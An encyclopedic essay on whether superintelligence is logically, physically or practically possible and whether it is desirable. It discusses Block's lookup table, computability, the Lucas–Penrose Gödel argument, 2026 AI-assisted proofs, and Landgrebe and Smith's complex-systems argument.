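# Is Superintelligence Impossible, Impractical or Undesirable?

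## What "superintelligence" and "possible" mean

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed the best human performance in practically all cognitive domains, from mathematics and engineering to persuasion and political judgment. The idea dates from the early decades of computing, and mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since then over whether such a system could exist, whether people could build one, and whether they should try. The claims that superintelligence is impossible, impractical or undesirable sound similar, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

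"Superintelligence cannot exist" is a claim about every possible machine, so only logic, mathematics or the laws of physics can support it. Decades of failed projects would not prove it, but one working example would refute it. "Nobody can practically build it" is a claim about knowledge, money, materials and time. Failed projects, cost estimates and rates of progress all count as evidence for or against it, and the answer can change when someone finds a cheaper method. "Nobody should build it" depends on forecasts of what the system would do and on judgments about which risks some people may impose on others. A working superintelligence would not refute this claim, and its defenders might see the machine as the disaster they had warned about.

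### Superintelligence, AGI and consciousness

The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good also expected an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later popularized the word "superintelligence". *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains in nearly all fields, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026), similarly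 describes an intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest".

These differences in wording affect what an impossibility proof must show. Read literally, Good's "all" is impossible to satisfy, because a careful child already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly and no machine can far surpass that. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows such exceptions, so a proof against it has to cover a large share of what minds do. The definitions also differ in what they compare the machine with. In 1998 Bostrom compared it with the best individual brains. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation. The 2014 book adds "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above the combined intellect of humanity. An argument could conceivably rule out strong superintelligence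 without ruling out a machine that outthinks every individual scientist.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. Google DeepMind's 2025 definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Anything that greatly exceeds people in practically all domains also meets this definition, so a proof that AGI is impossible would rule out superintelligence too, but a proof that AGI is possible would leave open how much further a machine could go. Some authors use "AGI" for something more demanding. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a standard view on which an AGI must be behaviorally indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks, and points out that superintelligence need not pass through that stage. Showing that no machine can be humanlike in this strict sense would not rule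 out one that does science far better than any human, but in a recognizably nonhuman way.

None of these definitions mentions experience. Bostrom explicitly left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The claim that no computer can feel anything therefore bears on whether superintelligence is possible only if a large part of cognitive performance depends on feeling.

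Superintelligence is defined by comparison with the best human performance, which has limits, so it does not require omniscience. A superintelligence would be subject to the same mathematics and physics as everyone else, and there would be things it could not predict or prove. Showing that no machine can know everything therefore does not show that superintelligence is impossible.

### Grades of possibility

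"Cannot" is at least as ambiguous as "superintelligence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) lists ten "cannot" sentences that all seem true, but for different reasons. Nothing can travel faster than light, because a law of nature excludes it. You cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. You cannot promise to come and then stay at home, because it is wrong. A speaker can accept a claim in one of these senses and reject it in another at the same time. In the entry's example, Caesar could have left the palace, since the doors were unlocked, but he also could not have left, since he had promised to meet Cleopatra there.

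In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett sorted some of these senses into four nested grades: logical, physical, biological and historical. On the traditional account he gives, something is logically possible if one can describe it without contradiction. Superman, who flies faster than light, is logically possible, but "Duperman", who flies faster than light without moving anywhere, is not. Physical possibility also requires consistency with the laws of nature, which rules out Superman. A horse with large enough wings to fly is probably physically possible, although it might have to be tiny.

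Even the most lenient grade of possibility is hard to establish. Dennett asks how anyone could tell whether a time-travel story is subtly self-contradictory or merely at odds with physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related difficulty from the work of the philosopher Saul Kripke. Gold has atomic number 79, and on Kripke's view a substance with any other number would not be gold, so gold with atomic number 78 is impossible. Chemists had to discover this by investigation, because reasoning alone could not have revealed it. Being able to imagine a superintelligence without seeing a contradiction therefore shows rather little about whether one is possible, and so does finding it unimaginable.

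For a technology, the next grade after physical possibility is feasibility. A winged horse might be physically possible, yet evolution may have no route to it, because mammals descend from four-limbed ancestors and a horse with wings would need six limbs. Dennett doubts that the line is sharp even here, since the change might be impossible or only astronomically unlikely.

Nicholas Southwood's *The feasibility issue* reviews political philosophers' attempts to define feasibility for human projects. An outcome can be very unlikely and still feasible. Australia is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu, for example, but it easily could. A better test, from Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood, is that an outcome is feasible for someone who would be reasonably likely to achieve it if they tried. By that test, a government cannot feasibly eradicate recreational drug use, because no effort has a reasonable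 prospect of working. The test also separates two predictions about AI that people often confuse, that nobody will build superintelligence and that nobody could. The first may be true because nobody will want to build it, in which case it is no evidence for the second.

The Brennan and Southwood test has counterexamples. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps has a phobia of jellyfish so strong that he cannot try to rescue someone from water containing them. He would succeed if he tried, but many people would deny that the rescue is feasible for him. David Wiens proposes instead that a result is feasible only if people could reach it from their current stock of resources, including technology, institutions and motivation. Southwood replies that this condition is not enough, since winning ten lotteries in one day would meet it. "Current stock" is also too narrow for long-term technology, since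 nobody in 1900 yet had the means to reach the Moon. A more useful standard is what people can achieve with knowledge, resources and time that they could obtain. Feasibility in that sense seems to come in degrees, and claims about it often need to specify a date.

Some philosophers treat cost as part of feasibility, but Southwood gives a good reason to separate the two. A ruinously expensive plan is still an option, unlike an infeasible one, and people may rightly choose it if the alternatives are worse. For example, in 1980 physicists in Berkeley used a particle accelerator to turn bismuth into gold, at a cost far above the price of gold, so making gold this way is feasible but not worth the money.

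Judging whether a project is desirable means considering everyone it affects, including people who never agreed to it. Leaded gasoline was cheap and worked well in engines, but governments banned it because lead damages children's brains. Desirability also doesn't depend on the earlier grades. Whatever is feasible must be physically possible, and whatever is physically possible must be logically possible, but people can reasonably want or dread things they will never achieve. Someone can therefore call superintelligence undesirable without knowing whether anyone could build it, though banning it makes sense only if there is some chance that someone could.

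### Block's lookup table

An imaginary machine shows how far apart two of these grades can be. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), considered a refined version of the idea behind the test, that being intelligent, at least in conversation, means being able to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Block's counterexample is a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that match everything said so far, picks one, and types its next line. Its behavior is flawless, but it only matches strings of characters. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behavior as well as on the behavior itself.

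Block's definition covers anything the judge might type, so the table needs an entry for every possible message. On a keyboard with 100 characters, the number Dennett uses in a similar calculation, there are 100<sup>40</sup> = 10<sup>80</sup> possible messages of 40 characters, such as "Do you expect it to rain this afternoon?" Dennett cites an estimate of 10<sup>80</sup> for the number of protons, neutrons and electrons in the observable universe. Every atom contains at least one proton, so by this estimate the table would need at least as many entries as there are atoms in the observable universe just to cover a first message of that length.

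Most of those messages are gibberish, so a fairer count assumes a cooperative judge. Let each of the judge's remarks be ten words long, and suppose that only ten words would make sense at each position. There are then 10<sup>10</sup> possible remarks. If the table holds a single reply for each sequence of *n* remarks, it needs

(10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup> = 10<sup>10*n*</sup> entries.

Eight remarks bring the total to 10<sup>80</sup>. Ten remarks, a few minutes of typing, bring it to 10<sup>100</sup>, or a hundred billion billion entries for every particle. Packing many entries into each particle would help only briefly, since every further remark multiplies the table by ten billion. The lookup machine is logically possible but physically impossible. Block's argument still holds, because he needed only a case in which two systems *could* behave alike while one of them has no intelligence.

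The calculation rules out only conversation by lookup. People converse using a brain of about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, working out their replies as they need them. Bostrom estimated the brain's processing power at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, which is tiny compared with 10<sup>100</sup>.

The claim that no machine will ever be superintelligent covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. An author who argues for it from the limits of one technique has to show that every alternative has the same limits. For example, a balloon cannot reach the Moon because it needs air to float in, but a rocket does not need air.

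Block's conclusion also doesn't settle whether superintelligence is possible in practice, because the definitions above concern performance. A reader who agrees with Block may deny that some future machine really thinks, but the machine could still outperform every human scientist.

### What computers can work out

Several of the strongest impossibility claims rest on the theory of computation. An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that someone could follow without insight, like the schoolbook method of long division. A problem is computable if some algorithm gives the right answer to every case of it after finitely many steps, with no limit on time or memory. Searching Block's table is a simple algorithm, so the machine's task is computable, and the only obstacle is the table's size.

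Some problems have no algorithm. The standard example, which goes back to a proof that Turing published in 1936, is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose that a program H always decided this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, running forever if P would stop and stopping if P would run forever. When D is given its own text, it must therefore run forever if it stops and stop if it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Solving the halting problem is thus impossible in principle, however fast the hardware. This would count against superintelligence only if people could do something that the theorem shows machines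 cannot.

A problem is intractable if it is computable but needs resources that grow so fast with its size that nobody can solve large cases in practice. Checking every possible selection from *n* items takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps, which is 1,024 for ten items and about 10<sup>90</sup> for 300. An intractability result rules out exact solutions to all cases of a problem, but does not by itself rule out doing far better than people do. For chess on boards of any size, for example, mathematicians have proved that the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. Computers still beat every human player on the ordinary board, because they do not need perfect play to win.

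The Church–Turing thesis connects the informal idea of an algorithm with a precise one, the Turing machine. Turing described this as an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. The thesis, which he and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that such a machine can work out anything a person could by following step-by-step instructions with unlimited time and paper. It can't be proved outright because "step-by-step instructions" is an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that several very different attempts to make the idea precise all picked out the same class of problems. Turing also devised a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine and which, as Block notes elsewhere, contains the essence of the programmable digital computer in mathematical form. So if no Turing machine can solve the halting problem,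 no digital computer can either. The thesis covers only what can be done by following instructions. The claim that a computer could also simulate any physical process, including a brain, is separate and stronger.

### The argument from brains

The usual case for possibility starts with the human brain. Brains are physical systems that produce intelligence, so some physical system can produce intelligence. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), a public conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers, Dennett applied this reasoning to conscious machines. He said that people are conscious and are "robots made of robots made of robots", with no secret ingredient, so in principle one could make something like them from other materials. The inference from "it exists" to "it is possible" is hard to dispute, so an opponent has to attack the premises, for instance by denying that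 brains are wholly physical or that they produce intelligence by physical means alone.

The argument does not show that people can build such a system. Dinosaurs existed too, but Dennett points out that even a complete set of dinosaur DNA could not re-create one without a dinosaur's ovary to "read" it, and those ovaries are extinct. Evolution produced the brain, but whether engineers can build an equivalent is a question of feasibility. Computing speed settles only part of that question. In 1998 Bostrom projected that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second between about 2015 and 2024, and they did so around 2018. But he insists in the same paper that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware, and the existence of brains does not show what program to run.

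The argument also doesn't show that a machine could far exceed people, just as the cheetah proves that an animal can run at 100 kilometers an hour but not that one could run at 1,000. There are reasons to doubt that the human level is a ceiling. Calculators and chess programs passed it long ago in their own domains, and Chalmers observes in Brockman's transcript that the hundred billion or so human minds so far fill only "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. It would be a strange coincidence if the best possible mind lay in that corner. But the size of the space doesn't guarantee that anything better is within reach. Dennett's example of a vast space is a library of every possible 500-page book, almost all of which are gibberish.

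Whether some physical system could be superintelligent is also a different question from whether some computer could be. If brains do something that no algorithm can do, a machine that used the same physics might match them, but no digital computer could, however fast.

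## Lucas and Penrose: the argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem in logic proves that human minds can do something no algorithm can. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989 and added a theory about the physics of the brain.

### Gödel's theorem

The logician Kurt Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof in such a system. It is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then this one". A computer can check such a list without understanding it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

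Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system that includes the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statement of arithmetic unproved. The checking condition is essential because a system could otherwise take every truth of arithmetic as an axiom and leave none unproved. No algorithm could tell which statements were axioms of such a system.

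For each system, Gödel's proof constructs a true statement that the system cannot prove. Gödel gave every symbol a number and used these to turn each formula into a single number. If "0" has the number 6 and "=" has the number 5, for example, the formula 0 = 0 becomes 2<sup>6</sup> × 3<sup>5</sup> × 5<sup>6</sup> = 243,000,000, and anyone can recover the formula by factoring that number into primes. Whole proofs get numbers in a similar way. Checking a proof is then a calculation, so "formula number *n* has a proof" is a statement about whole numbers, which the system can express.

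The next step is to make a formula refer to itself. Consider the formula "Putting the number *n* into the blank of formula number *n* gives a formula that has no proof", where *n* marks the blank. This formula also has a number, *k*. Putting *k* into its blank produces a sentence, G, which states that putting *k* into the blank of formula number *k* gives a formula that has no proof. The formula this gives is G itself, so G is true exactly if the system does not prove G.

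Suppose the system proved G. The proof would have a number, and the system could confirm by calculation that this number encodes a proof of G. It would then also prove the negation of G, and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves G, which is what G states, so G is true.

This reasoning is simple enough to carry out inside the system, so the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

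### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. Written down as rules and axioms, these form a formal system, and the arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
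2. If the machine is consistent and can do basic arithmetic, the system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that this sentence is true.
4. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the machine is not a complete model of the person's mind.
5. The same reasoning works against every machine that anyone might propose, so no machine is a complete model of a mind.

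An engineer could respond by adding the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, or by adding an operation that supplies new Gödel sentences forever. Lucas replied that the improved machine still follows a finite set of rules, so it has a new Gödel sentence. Turing had already objected in 1950 that beating one machine is a petty triumph, because another machine could answer the question and nobody can beat all machines at once. Lucas accepted this but thought it irrelevant. He compared the debate to a game in which his opponent must put forward one definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. For Lucas, a single trivial failure is enough, because the question is whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior.

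### Penrose's versions

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect, Lucas (2003) conceded that Turing's theorem would have been easier to prove and applies more directly to machines. Penrose based his argument on that theorem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He supposes that A is a reliable procedure for showing that computations run forever. Given a program and an input, A stops only if the program would never stop on that input. As in the proof about the halting problem, a programmer can write a second program that takes the text of any program and applies A to that program running on its own text. When the second program runs on its own text, it stops only if A shows that it never stops. Since A is reliable, the program must run forever. Anyone who knows that A is reliable can therefore see that this computation never stops, although A cannot establish it.

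Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use any algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths. They might still use one that they cannot know to be sound, perhaps because it is too complicated to understand. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he had argued that this is unlikely, because mathematicians convince one another by breaking arguments into steps that every mathematician can see are right.

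The 1994 book also has a second argument, which is meant to work without anyone inspecting the algorithm. Suppose a mathematician knows that she is sound, and assumes that she is equivalent to some formal system F. She can then conclude that F is sound, and that F stays sound if the statement that she is equivalent to F is added to it. She therefore accepts the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system. But whatever she can establish under her assumption should be provable in the enlarged system, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that she is not equivalent to F, whatever F may be.

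If mathematicians think with their brains and no computer can do what they do, the brain must use a physical process that no computer can simulate. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not supply one, since a conventional computer can simulate a quantum computer, although perhaps exponentially more slowly. Penrose proposed that the missing process belongs to a future theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity. He and the anesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff looked for it in microtubules, protein tubes inside neurons and other cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states their proposal needed would last at most about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds there, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and colleagues recalculated and got up to 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds. Even states that lasted much longer would not show that the process is noncomputable,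 and nobody has found a noncomputable process in nature, so the case for the new physics rests almost entirely on the argument from Gödel.

### Does anyone know that they are consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam found the main weakness in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument. Given a machine M, a person can usually prove only that if M is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and M can prove that too. To show that the sentence itself is true, the person has to know that M is consistent, and there is no obvious way to find that out if M is complicated enough to match a mathematician.

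People do seem to know that simple systems are consistent. Nearly all mathematicians believe that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so they accept the corresponding Gödel sentence. But a computer working from the axioms of set theory can prove the same sentence, because set theory proves that standard arithmetic is consistent. Since a machine can prove another machine's Gödel sentence, as Lucas does, the ability to do so is not evidence of being more than a machine.

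Lucas reports that Putnam suggested to him in conversation that people are machines, but inconsistent ones. Lucas replied that an inconsistent formal system proves every statement, whereas people are selective about what they assert. They contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw one of the two claims when they notice. He also argued that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of one's own consistency, and that a person can still have good informal reasons for believing in it and has to assume it in order to think at all.

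This is a fair description of how people handle contradictions, but it does not give them the knowledge that step 3 requires, because someone determined to remove contradictions can still miss one. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a careful axiomatic foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. If informal confidence is good enough for people, a machine could have it too. A program could assert that its own methods are reliable and withdraw statements that led to contradictions.

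Lucas thought that such a self-correcting machine would still have a Gödel sentence, since it would still follow definite rules. A result Putnam proved in 1965 weakens this reply. The statements a self-correcting program eventually settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system, because there may be no general way to tell which of its present statements it will later retract. Gödel's theorem therefore need not apply to the statements it settles on, even though the program is an ordinary algorithm.

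In a 1962 reply to Lucas, also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel*, C. H. Whiteley called the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He gave the example of a sentence like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. It would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else's mind has a power that Lucas's lacks.

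Chalmers criticized Penrose's second argument in a similar way in 1995. Penrose had blamed the contradiction on the supposition that the mathematician is equivalent to F, but Chalmers showed that a contradiction arises without that supposition. It follows from the assumption that she knows herself to be sound, together with modest assumptions about how she reasons about her own beliefs. She can consider a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". If she believed it, it would be false. Since she knows that her beliefs are all true, she concludes that she does not believe it. But that is what the sentence means, so now she does believe it. The argument does not assume that she is a machine, so even a non-mechanical mind cannot know its own soundness in this sense.

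Penrose answered in 1996 that he meant only "unassailable" judgments about statements that a particular computation never stops, not beliefs in general. This restriction avoids the simplest form of the paradox. However, his argument also has the mathematician reason about whether she is sound and whether she is F, and those claims are not statements of this kind. Chalmers's objection therefore still seems to apply to an essential part of the argument.

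The logician Solomon Feferman, also writing in 1995, corrected several technical errors in Penrose's treatment of Gödel's theorems, though Penrose said the errors did not affect his conclusion. Feferman agreed with him that mathematicians do not find proofs by mechanically deriving consequences from axioms. But how they find proofs is a separate question from which theorems they prove, and everything they ever prove could follow from one set of axioms. The same distinction applies to a neural network that has learned mathematics from examples, so finding proofs unmechanically doesn't show that the discoverer is not a computer.

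Gödel drew a weaker conclusion. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every machine even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human mind could ever solve. If some consistent machine matched human mathematical ability exactly, its Gödel sentence would be true, but people could not prove it either. Gödel believed that the mind does surpass machines, but he did not claim that his theorem proved it. According to the logician Hao Wang, he accepted that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people could discover it by experience without being able to prove that it was equal. His 1951 argument also concerns an idealized mind with unlimited time and memory, which no real mathematician has.

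### What would follow if the argument worked

If the argument succeeded, it would refute what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* calls "strong artificial intelligence", the view that people could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. It would not rule out superintelligence, because a superintelligence may still fall short of people in a few domains. Lucas himself expected machines to outdo human minds at particular tasks, and wrote that "however much better" a machine became "in nearly all respects", it would keep this one weakness.

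The weakness would also be very hard to exploit. To defeat a particular AI system in Lucas's game, a person would have to know that everything the system could ever assert about arithmetic is consistent. Current language models make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, so their assertions are not consistent and step 2 does not apply to them.

The argument also applies only to machines that run algorithms. If Penrose were right about the brain, engineers might learn to use the same physics in an artificial device, a possibility he discussed in 1994. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might stop being predictable from its parts and get the Gödel question right. He would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine. Calling it a mind instead of a machine does not affect whether it could outperform every scientist.

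### The AI proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, the subject in which Lucas and Penrose had claimed humans have a special ability. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on October 6, each on a well-known open problem. Only some of these came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step, but three results from November all came with Lean proofs.

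The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20 that he had worked on with an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of the collaboration in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. By that account, Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the model to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

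Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a conventional paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers checked the proof within a day. Dozens of them compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step.

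Two of those checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, but these proofs assume set theory. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second theorem, set theory cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Human mathematicians who work from the same axioms make the same assumption.

On November 24 OpenAI released an AI system's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture is about polytopes, the counterparts of polygons in any number of dimensions. It held that one can always travel between two corners along fairly few edges, at most some polynomial in the number of dimensions and flat sides. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 to try to settle the question. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly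 LP!*, accepted the disproof without reading it because it has a Lean certificate. She adds that its practical relevance is limited. According to an AI model she consulted, the smallest counterexample the disproof constructs has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions.

The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on November 6. The result implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer cannot need exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes a research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, that had a complete proof on the third day of its run. The proof checker Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives a second reason to believe the proof: human experts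 have gone through it and understood it. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof themselves with some more years.

None of this refutes the argument as Lucas and Penrose stated it. Each proof is a derivation in Lean's formal system, and if that system is consistent, it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Lucas never denied that machines could prove hard theorems. Refuting him by example would require a machine that can do everything a mind can do, and no list of theorems, however impressive, shows that a machine can do that.

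The proofs do count heavily against a practical conclusion that readers might draw from the argument, that computers lack mathematical insight and so will only ever assist human mathematicians. The Riemann hypothesis even belongs to the narrow class of statements in Penrose's 1996 reply. It is equivalent to the claim that a particular computation never stops, because mathematicians can write a program that looks for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. People tried to prove the hypothesis for more than a century and a half before one of them succeeded, using a machine that, by his own account, supplied much of the insight.

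Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, drew a more careful lesson from the same part of logic. They argued that because no algorithm can decide which statements are provable, finding proofs will remain hard for computers for essentially the same reason that it is hard for people. They found that three earlier computer successes all used brute-force search on statements that a single finite example could settle, and they expected the same of foreseeable results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not fit this pattern. No finite set of examples could prove the hypothesis, and blind search could not have found an argument whose explanation, according to Häggström, runs to more than 250,000 pages. Dean and Naibo are still right that every machine will leave some problems unsolved, but if the difficulty is the same for people and machines,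 it is no reason to expect people to stay ahead.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the new results are not proofs, because a proof must give people insight and, in their view, these have not. This objection has some force against 17 million lines of code, but not against the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which researchers at MIT and Stanford understood well enough to write an exposition of it for other experts. The objection also concerns the insight people gain from a proof, whereas superintelligence is defined by performance. A machine that correctly settles questions people could not, by reasoning too long for them to follow, outperforms them at that task.

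## Landgrebe and Smith: the claim that intelligence cannot be modelled

Penrose thought that brains use a kind of physics that no computer can simulate. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith 2022), the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without appealing to new physics. They accept that the brain obeys the known laws of nature, but argue that nobody will ever be able to describe it mathematically well enough for a computer to do what it does. The second edition (Landgrebe and Smith 2025) keeps this core argument.

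### The argument

Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with problems in the human world about as adequately as people do. Slightly simplified, their argument is:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and central nervous system) in software.
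3. Emulating a system's behavior in software requires a mathematical model that predicts the behavior.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. So nobody can emulate it in software, and AGI is impossible.

The definition covers anything more intelligent than people, so the argument would rule out superintelligence too, at least if a superintelligence must first match people at everything. It would also rule out machines much less intelligent than people. Landgrebe and Smith say that no machine will ever have the general cognitive performance of a crow.

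They also argue against the "Singularity", the point at which AI development would become irreversible and uncontrollable. To reach that point, a machine would have to design one more intelligent than itself, and in the early stages it would have to persuade people to help. They argue that only an AGI could do that, and that AGI is impossible.

The book uses "complex" as a technical term for systems with seven features, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon 2024). A complex system gains and loses parts, and it has different kinds of parts that interact in different ways. Several fundamental forces act in it at once. Energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary keeps shifting. It is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones, and it is "non-ergodic", a term explained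 below. Living things have all seven features. The opposite is a "logic system", such as a simple device whose behavior engineers can predict from physics and logic.

A model is "adequate" in the book's sense if its errors are too small to matter for its intended purpose. No general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract one another, for example, but Simon points out that approximations were good enough for NASA to collect samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away and bring them back to Earth.

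Landgrebe and Smith also distinguish technical impossibility, which means only that today's technology cannot do something, from physical and mathematical impossibility. They say they mean mainly the mathematical kind, as with the halting problem, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

### Ergodicity

In an ergodic process, the average over time for one case equals the average over many cases at one moment. For example, if one person rolls a die a million times and a million people roll once each, both averages will be very close to 3.5.

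To show how the two averages can come apart, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth grows by half or shrinks by 40%, with equal chance. The average growth factor across players is

(1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large group rises by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical growth factor per round is therefore

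√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%.

Over 100 rounds the difference becomes enormous. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth at the end is $100 × 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about $13,150. A player who wins 50 rounds and loses 50 ends with $100 × 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players win the 56 or more rounds needed to come out ahead. The average is high because of a few extremely lucky players. More than half of the expected total comes from those who win at least 71 rounds, about one player in 60,000.

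Someone who knew only the group average would badly misjudge a particular player's prospects. But the gamble does not support step 4, because it is a non-ergodic process that a few lines of arithmetic describe completely. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example does not generalize, saying that real complex systems lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble easy to model. Their case therefore depends on how much pattern there is in intelligent behavior, which is an empirical question. There is clearly some, since they accept that language models produce mostly correct syntax, although they cite research according to which the models miss important syntactic principles.

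### From the gamble to machine learning

Language models and many other AI systems learn by adjusting their parameters to reduce their error on a set of examples. If the system is a function *f*, and the loss ℓ measures how far its output for an input *x* is from the right answer *y*, then the average error on *n* examples is

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>), *y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>), *y*<sub>*n*</sub>)].

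Users care about the expected error on cases the system will meet later. The standard theory gives conditions under which a low error on the examples is good evidence of a low error later, but it assumes that both sets of cases come from the same probability distribution. Suppose a restaurant chain had trained a program to forecast bookings from its records for 2015 to 2019. The program might have done very well when tested on other weeks from those years, but it would have been useless in April 2020, when the pandemic had closed most restaurants.

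Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are always changing in this way. They conclude that training data can never represent the situations an AGI would have to handle, and that good results on past data do not guarantee good results in the future.

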